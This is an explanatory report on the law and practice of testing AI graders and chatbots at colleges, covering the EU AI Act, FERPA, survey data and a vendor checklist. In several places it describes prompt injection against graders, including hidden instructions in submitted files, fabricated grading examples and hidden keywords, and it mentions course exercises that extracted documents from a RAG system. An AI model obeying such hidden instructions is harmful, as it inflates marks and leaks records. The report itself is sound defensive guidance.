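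Article 15, the part of the Act most relevant to manipulation, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. It sets no maximum attack success rate. It is also debatable whether a student counts as an unauthorised third party, since the college asked the student to submit an essay.

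These duties apply to education tools from 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards arrived late. The AI Act also covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems within it, under Article 2 as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

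A high-risk system already in use before the deadline comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private college could therefore buy an AI grading tool in 2026 and keep it outside these rules for years, though replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Whether a public university counts as a public authority may depend on the country.

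### American law and guidance

The United States has no federal law that sorts education tools by risk in this way. Its main student-privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), restricts how colleges that receive federal education funds disclose student records. FERPA is relevant to an agent that might forward an adviser's files to a stranger, but it has little bearing on a grader that awards an undeserved 12, because inflating a mark does not disclose student records.

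Robertson and Young advise colleges to audit AI systems for compliance with FERPA and to put AI-specific terms, including indemnities, into vendor contracts. They also warn that a written rule that staff don't follow can be used as evidence against the college in court. Adopting a long AI policy and ignoring it may therefore be worse than adopting a short one.

The course outline from EDUCAUSE (2026) refers security staff to two voluntary documents for technical guidance. The Top 10 for LLMs, from the non-profit software security group OWASP, lists common risks, including prompt injection. AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines and classifies attacks on machine learning. Colleges and vendors can use the same terms from these documents in their contracts, but neither document sets a score that a grader or chatbot must reach.

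Over four sessions in May 2026, course participants attacked a practice university chatbot and extracted documents from a RAG system. They then added input checks and output filters and retried their attacks. This is a sensible way to learn, but a defence that stops the attacks its builder knows about may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Whether colleges test their tools

Published figures on testing are poor. In its 2026 advertisement for the course *Applied AI Security for Higher Ed Professionals*, EDUCAUSE claims that most security teams in higher education have never tested their AI systems for vulnerabilities, but it gives no data. EDUCAUSE runs the course with a training company.

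THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations have tested their AI systems by having people attack them, a practice called red-teaming. It also reports that 79% have no technical means of limiting what an agent may do and 68% have no switch to shut a system off. The figures come from a survey of 225 respondents across ten industries by Kiteworks, which sells data security products. If a tenth of the respondents were from education, the 6% represents one or two organisations. The article's headline also gives the figure as 6% of student-facing systems, not 6% of organisations.

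Flaherty and Custer's poll is small too, but it covers only colleges. In it, 47% of technology chiefs said their institution assesses AI tools for potential harm before students get them, and 21% said it reviews the tools' safety regularly. The question was about student safety in general, so a college could answer yes without ever having tried an injection. Strategies for using AI at work seem to be much more common than tests. AIR's *AI at Work in Higher Education* (2026), which covers the same survey of 1,960 employees as EDUCAUSE's January report, reports that 92% of respondents said their institution had such a strategy.

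### What to ask a vendor

A college that can't run a full test can still make a vendor show its results before signing. The experiments suggest asking it to:

- name the model inside the product and give notice before replacing it, since flagship models and cheap ones performed so differently as graders;
- report the average score improvement under attack, along with the grading scale and how much marks change when the grader scores the same clean work twice;
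- include attacks that contain no command, such as fabricated grading examples and hidden keywords;
- give success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts by people who know the defence;
- state the false-positive rate on honest student work, because 99.5% precision on a balanced test set can turn into one wrong flag in three;
- show exactly what text the model receives from a sample file;
- list every account and action that an agent can use;
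- hand over its written reasons if it claims an exemption from the EU's high-risk class, which the Act requires it to document.

The college can check the sixth item itself in a few minutes. Staff hide a nonsense word in a test document and look for it in the text the software extracts. If the word is there, the grader can receive hidden instructions too.

A vendor may reply that its product passed every test. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent tests, the true success rate could still be as high as

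$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Twenty failed attacks can't rule out a success rate of about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes around 300.

Few colleges have the staff for that. In the technology chiefs' poll, 73% named a shortage of IT personnel as a barrier to their digital plans. But 65% said their institution has or plans a collaborative purchasing agreement with other institutions, and 41% said the same of joint negotiations or partnerships with vendors. A purchasing group could pay for one thorough test of a grader and share the results with its members. Each college would still have to test its own chatbot, because campuses differ in which pages are approved and who can edit them.
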